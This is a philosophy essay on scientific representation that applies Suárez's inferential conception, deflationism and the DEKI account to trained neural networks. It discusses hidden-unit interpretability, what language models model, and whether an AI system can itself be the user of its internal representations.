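Suárez keeps both conditions in *Inference and Representation* (2024). In their review of the book, Brewer and Carrera (2024) quote a definition of force nearly identical to the 2004 one. As Hudson (2024) explains in another review, inferential capacity now has two parts. The user applies vertical rules to reason within the source and horizontal rules to get from the source to the target. In Galileo's case, the rule for the area of a triangle is vertical, and the rule that area stands for distance is horizontal.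 With the pens and paper, moving the pens until they touch is the vertical part, and taking this to mean that the ships collide is the horizontal part.

Neither condition mentions a particular means. According to Suárez, the inferential conception requires only that there be some means or other in each case.

### What needs a user

It matters for machines that only one of the two conditions depends on agents. Suárez holds that nothing has representational force unless agents have uses for it. Inferential capacity doesn't depend on any agent's existence or activity. The source needs an internal structure that would let informed people draw inferences about the target, whether or not anyone ever does. A means differs from both because someone has to be using it.

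Before any researcher examined the Othello network, it met the 2004 condition on capacity if an informed person could have worked out the board position from the structure of its states. But nobody yet intended to use those states to stand for the board, so they had no representational force. They also had no means of representation, unless some part of the network itself counts as a user.

In the pens and paper example, the pens have the same structure whether they stand for ships or for the sea, but they support different inferences. So capacity depends on which part of the source stands for which part of the target, as well as on the source's structure. Suárez (2010) accepts this and lists three things a source needs: parts with relations among them, an interpretation of those parts in terms of the target, and norms that separate correct inferences from incorrect ones. By 2015 Suárez was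 treating both force and capacity as features of how people use a source, not as properties of the source itself.

This weakens the suggestion that an unexamined network could have inferential capacity on its own. The structure of its states doesn't depend on anyone's activity, but that structure doesn't include a horizontal rule, such as "this pattern means a black disc on that square". People supply such rules in the practices Suárez describes.

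### The comparison with truth

Suárez calls the inferential conception deflationary, a term he takes from debates about truth. Nearly everyone in those debates accepts sentences such as this one:

> "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

On the correspondence theory, a sentence is true because it stands in a special relation to the facts. On the coherence theory, a true belief fits with the rest of a person's beliefs. Deflationists deny that truth has any deeper nature that could explain how we use the word. They would explain why "Snow is white" is true by talking about snow, not about truth.

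Suárez distinguishes three forms of deflationism about truth and applies each of them to representation:

| Version | Truth | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| No theory (from Frank Ramsey) | Calling a sentence true adds nothing to asserting it | There are no constituents, only means |
| Abstract minimalism (from Crispin Wright) | A few obvious principles define truth, but don't explain how people use the word in each subject | Force and capacity define representation, but each case also needs a means |
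| Use-based (from Paul Horwich) | Sentences like the one about snow define truth completely | The norms for using sources define representation |

The versions differ on whether representation has a definition. In 2004 Suárez claimed only that force and capacity are necessary for representation, whereas on abstract minimalism they are also jointly sufficient. On all three versions, no general relation between sources and targets explains why people can use one to learn about the other. If this is right, researchers who study networks should expect the explanatory relation to differ between networks, and perhaps between parts of the same network.

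The case for deflationism is weaker than the case against similarity and isomorphism, because showing that those two relations fail doesn't show that every other general account will fail. Nguyen (2025), in a review of *Inference and Representation*, points out that different means could have a common form even if they are not the same relation. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have little in common physically, but an economist can say what makes them all money by describing what they do. Perhaps a philosopher could do the same for means of representation.

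### Is the idea of a means clear enough?

Poznic complains that Suárez never properly explains what a means is. A means might be a general relation, such as similarity, or one particular instance of it. Suárez's 2003 list of examples also includes convention and instantiation, and it is unclear how these are relations between a source and a target. If the means can change with every user and every moment, we might need a separate theory for each.

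The 2010 definition helps with some of this. The ratio between two lengths is a general relation, and it is the means when someone uses it. Convention is better understood as a reason people use a certain relation than as a relation itself. Suárez (2010) expects accounts of means to proceed case by case, so he would not see the number of theories as a problem. Poznic might still reply that most of the cases involve similarity of some kind.

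The colour of the lines raises another difficulty. In a note to the 2004 paper, Suárez describes the means as a relation that holds between the source and the target. But if the lines are black and the steel is red, they don't share a colour, so a user who infers that the bridge is black is relying on a relation that doesn't hold. Yet Suárez counts the colour of the lines among the means.

One solution is to think of the means as a rule that the user follows, such as "the bridge is the colour of the lines". People can follow a rule even if it leads them to false conclusions. This fits Suárez's later view that a mapping from source to target is a rule for passing from claims about one to claims about the other. But the rule alone doesn't explain success. The rule about ratios works because the drawing preserves them, and the rule about colour fails because the drawing doesn't preserve colour.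 A full description of a means therefore has to include both the rule and whether the relation it assumes holds.

### Why do the inferences work?

The best-known objection to the inferential conception comes from Gabriele Contessa (2007). If force and capacity are all there is to say about representation, then reasoning from a model to the world is, in a phrase that Nguyen quotes, "as mysterious and unfathomable as soothsaying or divination". A fortune-teller also draws conclusions about one thing by examining another. Nguyen regrets that the 2024 book doesn't answer the objection, as do Brewer and Carrera.

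Nguyen sets out three possible responses. Suárez could decline to answer, which would suit his deflationary account but leave the mystery unresolved. He could instead point to the means in each case, or to the norms of the people who use the model.

The last two answers complement each other because they explain different things. The means explains why an inference from the drawing of the bridge succeeds, as the example of the ratios shows. But we also need to explain why users should draw some inferences and not others. The map of the London Underground shows the order of the stations but not the distances between them. Someone who measures the map to find out how far apart two stations are has misread it, because the conventions for using the map don't allow that inference.

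A deflationist can say that once we have described the means and the norms, nothing is left to explain, just as nothing is left to explain about the truth of "Snow is white" once we have described the snow. This is a good reply for drawings and maps, but it doesn't show that the two conditions are enough by themselves, because the explanation comes from facts the conditions leave out. The reply is also hard to apply to a trained network, because there are no conventions for reading its activations.

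### Could the account do without force?

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, think Suárez should have gone further. Their "thoroughgoing inferentialism" drops both representational force and denotation. On their view, a model represents a target if and only if scientists can justifiably draw conclusions from it that answer questions about the target.

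Their main example is a pair of equations for the numbers of prey ($x$) and predators ($y$):

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy \qquad\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

Prey multiply at rate $\alpha$ and predators die or leave at rate $\gamma$. The $xy$ terms account for meetings between the two, which reduce the prey and increase the predators. Both populations stay constant when $y=\alpha/\beta$ and $x=\gamma/\delta$. For example, if $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.01$, they stay constant at 50 prey and 10 predators.

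So far this is only mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues list five conditions for drawing a justified conclusion about real animals. The conclusion must answer a question the scientists are asking. The scientists must give the symbols a suitable interpretation, for example that $x$ is the number of rabbits in Canada. If the question calls for numbers, they need reliable measurements, such as estimates from the Hudson's Bay Company's fur records. The result must follow from the equations under that interpretation. Finally, no other fact can undermine the inference from the model to the world.

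These conditions take the role of representational force. The same equations can describe certain chemical reactions, but here they are about rabbits and lynxes because scientists have described the symbols in those terms. Someone who says that the model represents the animals is then endorsing some of the conclusions that scientists draw from it. Khalifa and colleagues compare this to saying "what Hannah said is true", which endorses Hannah's statement without adding to its content.

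The proposal gives a fuller answer to Contessa than Suárez does, because it explains what justifies an inference. Khalifa and colleagues also find a gap in Suárez's version, because the two conditions don't rule out the possibility that each case of representation depends on some substantial relation of its own, even if no single relation underlies them all.

However, the proposal has more trouble with bad models. When ecologists fitted the equations to the Canadian fur records, some results were so poor that they joked the rabbits were eating the lynxes. On this account, a poor model can still represent its target if it justifies at least a few relevant conclusions, but not if it justifies none. Suárez can say that even a completely wrong model represents its target, because force settles what the model is about and the conclusions don't have to be true.

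Thoroughgoing inferentialism also relies on language. Khalifa and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because they are explaining how models represent and can take for granted that words represent. That is fair for the equations, whose symbols scientists have put into words. It helps less with a network's activations when nobody has described them, because a justified inference would have no interpretation to start from.

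## What does a trained network represent for the scientists who use it?

Scientists who use a network describe its inputs and outputs, although nobody has described most of its activations in words. Duede discusses a network that Jha and colleagues trained in 2018 to predict the formation enthalpy of materials, which is the energy a compound releases or absorbs as it forms from its elements. Each input is the proportion of one element. For table salt, the sodium and chlorine inputs are both 0.5 and all the others are zero. The output is one number, the predicted energy. A chemist can use the network to reason about a compound that nobody has made, much as an engineer uses a drawing to work out the height of a tower.

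In this case the whole network is the source, the material is the target and the user is a person. The network fairly clearly represents the material for the chemist, but it is much less clear whether any units between input and output represent part of the material.

### What people choose and what training settles

Suppose an agronomist wants to predict the wheat yield of a field, $y$, in tonnes per hectare. For a linear regression, the agronomist picks the quantities that seem to matter, say rainfall $x_1$ (in hundreds of millimetres) and fertiliser $x_2$ (in tens of kilograms per hectare), and fits an equation to past harvests:

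$$y = 1 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$$

With 600 millimetres of rain and 50 kilograms of fertiliser, the predicted yield is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 tonnes. Every term has a meaning. The 0.5 means that fields with the same amount of fertiliser but 100 millimetres more rain yield half a tonne more on average. The agronomist needed the data to find the value 0.5, but knew what the number would mean before seeing it.

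If the agronomist trains a network instead, they choose only the data, the architecture (the network's layout), the loss function and the way numbers stand for rain, fertiliser and yield. Training settles the rest. Here are two networks that training might produce, each with two hidden units:

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $1 + 0.5\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_2$ |
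| Network B | $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1$ | $1 + 0.2\,h_1 + 0.3\,h_2$ |

Networks A and B both predict 5 tonnes for this field and agree on every other field, so no harvest data could give scientists a reason to prefer one. The first hidden unit in network A is the rainfall, 6, while in network B it is the rainfall plus the fertiliser, 11, a quantity no agronomist would have picked. Whether training produces A or B may depend only on the random starting weights.

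### A model needs a key

The DEKI account of representation, which Roman Frigg and James Nguyen set out in *Modelling Nature* (2020), helps identify what network B lacks. The name stands for denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation, and a walking map has all four. It denotes a particular stretch of country. It also exemplifies some of its own properties, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them, as a tailor's swatch does with its colour but not its size. The map exemplifies the distances between its symbols but not the weight of its paper.

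The key is the rule that turns facts about the model into claims about the target. On a map with a scale of 1 to 25,000, the key turns "4 centimetres apart" into "1 kilometre apart". In the last step, imputation, the user ascribes the resulting property to the target and concludes, perhaps falsely, that two villages are a kilometre apart. If the target does not exist, as with the ether, Frigg and Nguyen call the model an ether-representation but deny that it is a representation *of* anything.

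As with Galileo's triangle, a key doesn't have to rely on any obvious likeness. In 1949 the economist Bill Phillips built a machine in which water flowing between tanks stood for money flowing through an economy, so its key converts litres into pounds. Keys resemble Suárez's horizontal rules, and his "means of representation" would combine a key with the relation it relies on.

People have specified what every term in the agronomist's regression means, but for a network they specify only what the inputs and outputs mean. In the materials network, 0.5 in the sodium position means that half the atoms are sodium, and an output of −2.1 means that the compound releases 2.1 electronvolts per atom as it forms. Jha and colleagues had to decide these meanings before training so that they could compare the output with measured energies. They didn't need to decide what a value of 11 in a hidden unit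 would mean, and doing so wouldn't have improved training.

Anyone can read off the 11, but we lack a rule that turns it into a claim about the target. In a network as small as B, we can work out such a rule afterwards, but real networks have far too many units and layers for us to do this by inspection.

### Duede's case against reading the hidden units

Duede also starts from the input and output layers. Scientists take the numbers in these layers to denote states of a specific system, and the numbers match a data model of that system, so the network as a whole represents something. Duede then asks how fine-grained the representation is. In a fine-grained model, such as a regression, most of the parts, and the way they fit together, can be interpreted in terms of the target system. In a highly idealized model, many of the parts can't be interpreted this way.

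Duede's example of the second kind is the lattice gas, which physicists have used to study flowing liquids. Points jump between the corners of a grid in discrete steps, following a few simple rules. The large-scale pattern of movement resembles that of a real fluid, but someone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about what fluids are made of. Duede doesn't claim that networks are exactly like this. A lattice gas works for a broad class of fluids, whereas networks tend to fail outside the range of their training data.

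Researchers can't settle the matter by looking inside, because networks are opaque. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which Duede calls algorithmic, structural and runtime transparency. For a program that puts names in alphabetical order, algorithmic transparency is knowing that it keeps swapping neighbouring names that are in the wrong order. Structural transparency is being able to find the lines of code that do the swapping. Runtime transparency is knowing what happened in one actual run, for example that the program skipped a name because the file was damaged.

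According to Duede, deep networks lack the first two kinds. Nobody can state the high-level rules a network follows, so we can't tell directly *whether* its hidden units relate to parts of the target. Nobody can say how the weights carry out such rules either, so we can't tell *how* the units relate to the target. Researchers come closest to the third kind, since they can record every activation in a run, but a complete list of activations is not much help without the rules.

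The hidden units of an opaque network may still stand for something, but any case for interpreting them has to rest on indirect evidence, and Duede found the evidence available in 2023 too weak. Jha and colleagues, for instance, reported that the first layer of their network grouped elements by their positions in the periodic table, and that later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They took this as a sign that the network had learned some chemistry. Duede replies that they needed to prove that the layers have contents of this kind at all, and instead assumed it.

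That reply seems hasty. The inputs give each element its own position, and nothing in them makes sodium more like potassium than like chlorine, so the grouping must come from the energies in the training data. This is a discovery about the network, but it doesn't show that the predictions depend on the grouping or that any particular unit stands for a chemical family.

Duede is more persuasive about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. For a photograph of an eagle, a map might highlight the beak and white head, or it might highlight the background because the network has learned to use the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Shortcuts like this are common, and it is hard to know when a network is using one.

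Another argument, from Duede, is that we have no reason to expect an individual unit to have a definite meaning, because networks spread information across many units. If every unit helps to compute everything, changing one weight alters what all of them contribute. Adding a single training example, or just retraining the network, could give a unit a different role.

A *model-directed* interpretation explains how the network reaches its output, while a *world-directed* interpretation uses the network's workings to draw conclusions about the target. The periodic grouping supports a model-directed interpretation. A chemist who claimed to have learned from the network how compounds form would be giving a world-directed interpretation, and would need evidence that doesn't already assume the hidden units stand for parts of the material.

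This argument doesn't quite justify calling networks "highly idealized." Duede defines a highly idealized model as one with many parts that can't be interpreted, but the argument shows only that nobody had yet justified an interpretation. Later evidence could therefore change the conclusion.

### Neurons with one main job

Much of the newer evidence concerns neurons, as researchers call the hidden units in one kind of layer. For several years, most researchers thought that a typical neuron was polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron. This does little harm if those concepts rarely come up together. Polysemantic neurons would support Duede's view that individual units have no definite meaning.

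Cammarata, who helped propose that explanation and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was mostly mistaken. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

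Cammarata also examined Qwen3-32B, a language model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". A preliminary audit suggests that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Between 2 and 4 per cent remain unexplained.

The share of neurons that scientists can interpret depends heavily on what counts as having one main meaning. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

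One neuron began by responding to "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as a single function that has broadened. IBTimes UK reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on the thresholds, especially for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

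A stricter standard is whether a description of a neuron predicts what activates it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a passage about the *Titanic*, for example, looks very different from random text. A more impressive result is that the descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.

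A neuron in a language model multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. In research from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examine what each neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions if judged only by what activates it, but what it adds makes "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap find that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer.

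### What this changes for Duede's claim

If most neurons have one main role, Duede was wrong to expect their contents to be arbitrary, at least in these models. The point about retraining is also somewhat weaker. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and could understand most of the neurons in all of them. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. So a neuron's role may change from one training run to the next, but neurons still tend to have roles that people can describe.

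People's choices also affect how readable the hidden layers are. In the original image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and network size, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. The designers made the neurons easier to interpret without choosing what any of them would respond to.

However, a neuron can have one job without standing for any part of the target. The first hidden unit in network B adds rainfall to fertiliser, but nothing in the field corresponds to the sum. Similarly, the V-shape neuron responds to a feature of the outlines in a photograph, and taking it to stand for part of a car would be a mistake. "Responds to V shapes" is a model-directed interpretation, and we need more evidence for a world-directed one.

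A fine-grained model also needs an interpretation for most of its parts and for how they combine. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, come closer to what Duede asks for. They find small sets of neurons that carry out recognisable steps, such as going from a city to its state. Since that step follows a real relation between Dallas and Texas, it could supply one entry in a key for the hidden units.

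Researchers are a long way from a complete account of what a network's neurons do. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that they may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Larger models also give them more neurons to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

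These studies also concern text and photographs, where people already have words for most of what matters. In the materials network, a neuron might serve a single function that no chemist has a concept for. Researchers could describe when it is active and still not know which property of the material it corresponds to, if any.

The new findings show that people can write the key after they build the model, which DEKI allows. If researchers find a reliable rule for interpreting a hidden unit and start using it to reason about the target, they have supplied a key after training. How precisely they can recover what training settled is a separate question. Duede's claim is best understood as a report on which keys people had good reason to adopt in 2023. Parts of some language models now have good candidate keys, but the claim probably still holds for most scientific networks.

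### Does opacity matter as much as the link to the target?

Knowing what every hidden unit represents wouldn't tell a chemist whether to believe the network's predictions. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that opacity usually doesn't stop scientists from learning about the world from a network, and that the bigger obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target.

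Sullivan compares a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions with one that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Both are opaque. But dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can help them understand which lesions are dangerous. Scientists have much less evidence that the shape of a face is related to sexual orientation, and the second network might be relying on hairstyles or camera angles.

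Physical models support Sullivan's view. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, mentions a hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers used. Its users didn't need to know the exact laws of fluid mechanics, because they could assume that water flows in the model much as it does in the bay. But Ruyant points out that they could at least say in what respect the model was supposed to resemble the bay. Users of a large network usually can't say what its internal structure is supposed to resemble, or in what respect.

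Sullivan is therefore right about predictions, but evidence for the link doesn't show what the hidden units stand for. Networks A and B make the same predictions, so any harvest that supports one supports the other equally, even though their first hidden units respond to different things.

### What is a language model a model of?

For language models, people disagree about the key even at the two ends. Suppose that after the words "Venus is a", a model gives "planet" a probability of 0.9. Depending on what they take the target to be, users could interpret this in at least three ways:

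| Target | What the 0.9 means |
|---|---|
| The English language | English speakers would very often continue this way |
| Text that meets the makers' standards | "Planet" is a very suitable continuation |
| The world | Venus is very probably a planet |

Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, defend a version of the first answer. They argue that language models capture some of the *modal structure* of language, which concerns what could or would happen as well as what actually does. They compare language models to Kepler's model of the solar system, which leaves out forces but still implies that Venus must show a full set of phases, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. Similarly, a language model that accurately predicts new text captures something about which sentences are possible and likely, even if nothing in it resembles the mechanisms in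 a speaker's brain.

How good a language model is as a scientific model depends on what it is used to model. Ladyman and Nefdt think language models are good models of the texts they learn from and decent models of language learning, though language models train on far more words than any child hears. They are cautiously optimistic that language models can also model language itself. Some linguists, following Noam Chomsky, object that a language is a structure in the speaker's mind and that actual speech is a poor guide to it. For example, English grammar allows a sentence with a thousand "very"s in a row, but nobody says one. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that many other linguists reject this view of language.

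They also point out that scientific models often have surplus structure, parts that don't represent anything. The Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit places the Sun at rest in space, but nobody has to believe that it is. This fits Duede's view of hidden units, since a network could be a good model of language even if many of its units represent nothing.

But the claim about modal structure is fairly modest. A table of how often each English word follows another also predicts new text to some extent, so it captures a little modal structure too. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that capturing modal structure is a matter of degree, so the interesting question is how much of it a given model captures.

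Ruyant gives the second answer. On this view, the target depends on norms for using the model. Makers, institutions and established practice can all set these norms. Makers remove insults and sexual content from the training data and favour texts that resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then fine-tune the model, training it further to behave like a helpful assistant, partly using people's ratings. The resulting model also contains many facts that aren't part of the English language, such as the reclassification of Pluto in 2006. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic production that its makers constructed.

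People who talk to a chatbot are then using the model to imagine a conversation of this kind. Ruyant compares them to engineers who use a model to plan a bridge. A letter that a chatbot drafts is a fiction until someone sends it, just as the bridge is until someone builds it.

Ruyant gives three reasons why the model doesn't represent the world directly. First, tokens are often only pieces of words (one model splits "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"), and pieces of words don't stand for pieces of things. Second, the model learns from text instead of from measurements of the world. Third, its makers call it a *language* model.

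None of these is decisive, as Ruyant partly admits. The word "planet" stands for planets even though its letters don't stand for parts of a planet. A network trained on a century of thermometer records would naturally count as a model of the climate, even though it learned only from what people wrote down. The makers who use the name also encourage people to ask their products about the world. Ruyant calls this misuse, but it could become a proper use if norms can come from established practice and enough people consult chatbots this way.

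Ruyant's claims about errors are also in some tension. Ruyant holds that made-up facts are not a defect, since language models aren't meant to track the truth, but also includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text. If the makers' standards require a suitable answer to be true, a chatbot that invents a court case has misrepresented its target on Ruyant's own account.

The first two answers conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different users. A linguist who tests which sentence patterns are hard for a network to learn is using the network as a model of language, and does better with one that hasn't been fine-tuned. Someone who wants a polite letter relies on the standards that fine-tuning adds. To check that the network is any good, the linguist would compare its probabilities with the judgements of English speakers, while the letter writer only has to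 read the draft.

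## Can the AI system itself be the user of its internal model?

The chemist, the linguist and the letter writer are all people. But the Othello network can predict moves when nobody is looking at its activations. If its internal board represents something even then, rather than just being a structure that a researcher could later adopt as a representation, the user has to be the network or some part of it.

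Suárez's definition of a means of representation requires a user, but not necessarily a human one. However, representational force depends on competent and informed users, and it is odd to call a layer of a network competent or informed.

### Reasons to think that only people can be users

Bas van Fraassen's principle is that one thing represents another only if it is "used, made, or taken" to represent it in a certain way. Times Higher Education's *Book of the week* illustrates this with Bacon's painting after Velázquez. An art critic may take the painting to be a reworking of Velázquez's canvas, while a casual visitor may take the same painting to be a portrait of the Pope, so the difference lies in how they take it.

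Nothing similar seems to happen inside a network. A later layer multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, and it would do the same arithmetic if the numbers had nothing to do with Othello. The principle doesn't exclude machines outright, because a machine can use something without taking it to be anything, as a watermill uses the flow of a river. But van Fraassen means using a thing *to represent*, so anyone who thinks a machine can be a user has to explain how its use differs from the watermill's.

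Callender and Cohen also give people a special role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they hold that all representations owe their status to a core of fundamental ones, which are mental. A stop sign, for example, represents a command only because of what people believe and intend. The Othello network's states may get their content from researchers' minds in the same way, in which case the researchers are the users. Or the states may belong to the fundamental core, but Callender and Cohen leave it to the philosophy of mind to explain how anything gets into that core. Their view therefore implies that nobody can make a network a user by stipulation, but leaves open whether a network can be one.

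Programmers sometimes stipulate what parts of a system mean without noticing. One kind of AI program stores "goals" and "plans", and people say it has an "intention" once it activates a plan. Müller (2007) objects in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* that these are our names for parts of a mechanism and mean nothing to the system. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) likewise distinguish in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* between the meaning designers assign to the labels inside a robot and any meaning the robot itself assigns to them.

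### The regress of inner readers

Someone who reads a map knows that the blue lines stand for rivers. If part of the network read the internal board in the same way, it would have to know that a certain pattern stands for a black disc on a certain square. That knowledge would itself represent something, so a second reader would have to understand it. A third would have to understand what the second knew, and so on without end, so no state in the series would ever get its content.

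Müller finds a version of this problem in the work of Mark Bickhard, who asks for whom the brain encodes information. Müller sees only two solutions. One is to explain representation through natural functions without any encoding, an approach Müller thinks has failed. The other is to stop treating mental representations as causes.

But the regress assumes that the user is a small reader inside the system and that this reader has to understand what it reads. John Searle's Chinese room is a good case for questioning the first assumption. In a room, an English speaker who understands no Chinese follows a rulebook that pairs Chinese inputs with Chinese outputs. A common reply is that the person and the rulebook together do understand Chinese. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, notes that on this reply the agent is the whole room. Even someone who doubts that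 the room understands Chinese can accept that the user could be the whole system, while its parts only pass symbols or numbers along.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of a consumer removes the need for the second assumption. A consumer is a later part of a system that takes an internal state as input and acts on it. When a fly passes a frog, a state in the frog's brain sets off its tongue. The mechanism that moves the tongue only has to respond in a way that feeds the frog when a fly is there, and it can do this without understanding that the state means "fly". What the state is about then depends partly on what the mechanism evolved to do. Honeybees respond similarly to each other's dances. As Freeborn describes, the angle and duration of a returning bee's dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Other bees in effect average several dances and fly to the right place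 without being able to do trigonometry.

Having a consumer is not enough to make a state a representation, however. Every layer of a network uses the previous layer's activations, so every state would qualify. We also need to specify what the consumer does with the state.

### Models learned by acting

Pesonen's *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* gives the account closest to Suárez's, applying pragmatic inferentialism to mental models. On this view, anything can represent anything if it is adequate for some user's purpose. A pepper mill can stand for a Lithuanian city if someone stipulates that it does.

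Stipulating requires a mind, so explaining mental models by stipulation would be circular. Pesonen explains them by interaction instead. An agent acts, observes what happens and gradually acquires a model of its situation. The model represents the aspects of the environment that matter for the agent's task, and its content lies in the predictions and other inferences it supports.

Pesonen draws on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. A *model-based* learner also learns what each action leads to. This matters when the goal changes, as when an animal that has learned to press a lever for food is now full. If the animal is model-free, its stored value for pressing the lever is out of date and will change only slowly. A model-based animal can stop at once,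 because it has learned that the lever produces food and it doesn't want food. It seems to draw an inference, and it doesn't need language to do so.

Pesonen uses research on machines to explain minds, so applying the account to machines extends it. The extension seems fair, because the account's description of interaction doesn't require the agent to be alive. The account fits the Othello network less well, since that network learned from records of moves and never acted on a board.

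### What has to belong to the system

Freeborn is more exact about where the system ends and its human users begin. Freeborn's topic is understanding, not representation, but two of the conditions carry over. The agent is the whole deployed pipeline and not just the trained network:

$$\text{situation} \xrightarrow{\;\iota\;} \text{input} \xrightarrow{\;r\;} \text{activations} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} \text{scores} \xrightarrow{\;\delta\;} \text{answer}$$

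In the Othello case, $\iota$ turns the moves so far into tokens, the earlier layers $r$ turn the tokens into activations, the later layers $g$ turn the activations into a score for each square, and $\delta$ turns the scores into a prediction.

Freeborn calls the links between the pipeline and the world *bridge principles*, such as the principle that a certain token stands for placing a disc on a certain square. Bridge principles count as part of the system only if they stay fixed from deployment onwards, run automatically in normal operation and contribute to what the system can do. These requirements stop an observer from choosing a flattering interpretation afterwards. Someone who watched the four-state network for a year could pick whichever pairing of states with seasons gave the most correct answers, but that success would be due to the observer's choice of pairing.

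The other condition is that the system must have a fixed procedure of its own for deriving a claim about the target from a situation. A probe that researchers train afterwards to read the board off the activations isn't part of that procedure. A working probe is evidence that the activations carry information about the board, but it adds nothing to the network's competence. The probe would become part of the procedure if engineers built it into the system and made later steps depend on its readings.

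It is not always clear what belongs to the system. In one experiment, Freeborn trained a network on a doughnut-shaped surface. Given the coordinates of a point, the network outputs a number that should be zero if the point lies on the surface. It never outputs the number of holes. A separate program reconstructs the surface and calculates that it has one hole, so the system derives this number only if it includes the program. Freeborn's main description includes it, but a footnote treats the reconstruction step as a tool of the human investigator.

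The Othello network derives which moves are legal, and it doesn't output board positions either. Its internal board can still be a representation, just as an engineer can work out a tower's height from a drawing without reporting the length of the line drawn for it. But because the network doesn't output the board, the board's user, if it has one, must be in the later steps of the pipeline.

### Suárez's definition with the system as user

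If we combine consumers with Freeborn's conditions, we can put the system in the user's place. The result is a reconstruction, which neither Suárez nor Freeborn proposes:

> At a given time and in a given context, a relation between an internal state and a target is a means of representation for a system if the system relies on that relation, through its own procedure, to derive a result about the target from the state.

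"A procedure of its own" is one that meets Freeborn's conditions. A system relies on a relation if it has a consumer whose results are correct because the relation holds, and would tend to be wrong if it didn't. This replaces a person's grasp of a rule, such as "4 centimetres on the map is 1 kilometre on the ground". The definition assumes that the state has a target, so something else must determine what the target is.

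Freeborn trained another network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. A lookup table with one entry for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs could answer every question. The lookup is automatic, and it gives the right result because the entries match the sums, so the table passes the test as currently stated.

In one sense a lookup table should count as a representation, because a railway timetable represents the trains even though people only look things up in it. But finding an entry is hardly drawing an inference, since all the reasoning was done when the table was filled in. If one entry is missing, the lookup procedure can't work it out from the other 12,768. Freeborn's network behaved like such a table at first. It trained on 60 per cent of the pairs and soon got nearly all of them right, but did badly on the rest. Much later in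 training, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose sharply and became nearly perfect. By then it had a procedure that worked for all pairs.

We can exclude the table by also requiring the procedure to combine parts of the internal state, so that the relations among them affect the result.

In a simple thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch. Müller says the strip represents the temperature *for us*, because we use the thermostat for that purpose. The strip may also represent the temperature for the thermostat, since the switch is a consumer and the heating comes on at the right time because the bend matches the temperature. But the thermostat fails the stricter test, because the switch has nothing to combine. We can also explain everything that happens by saying that the strip pushes the switch.

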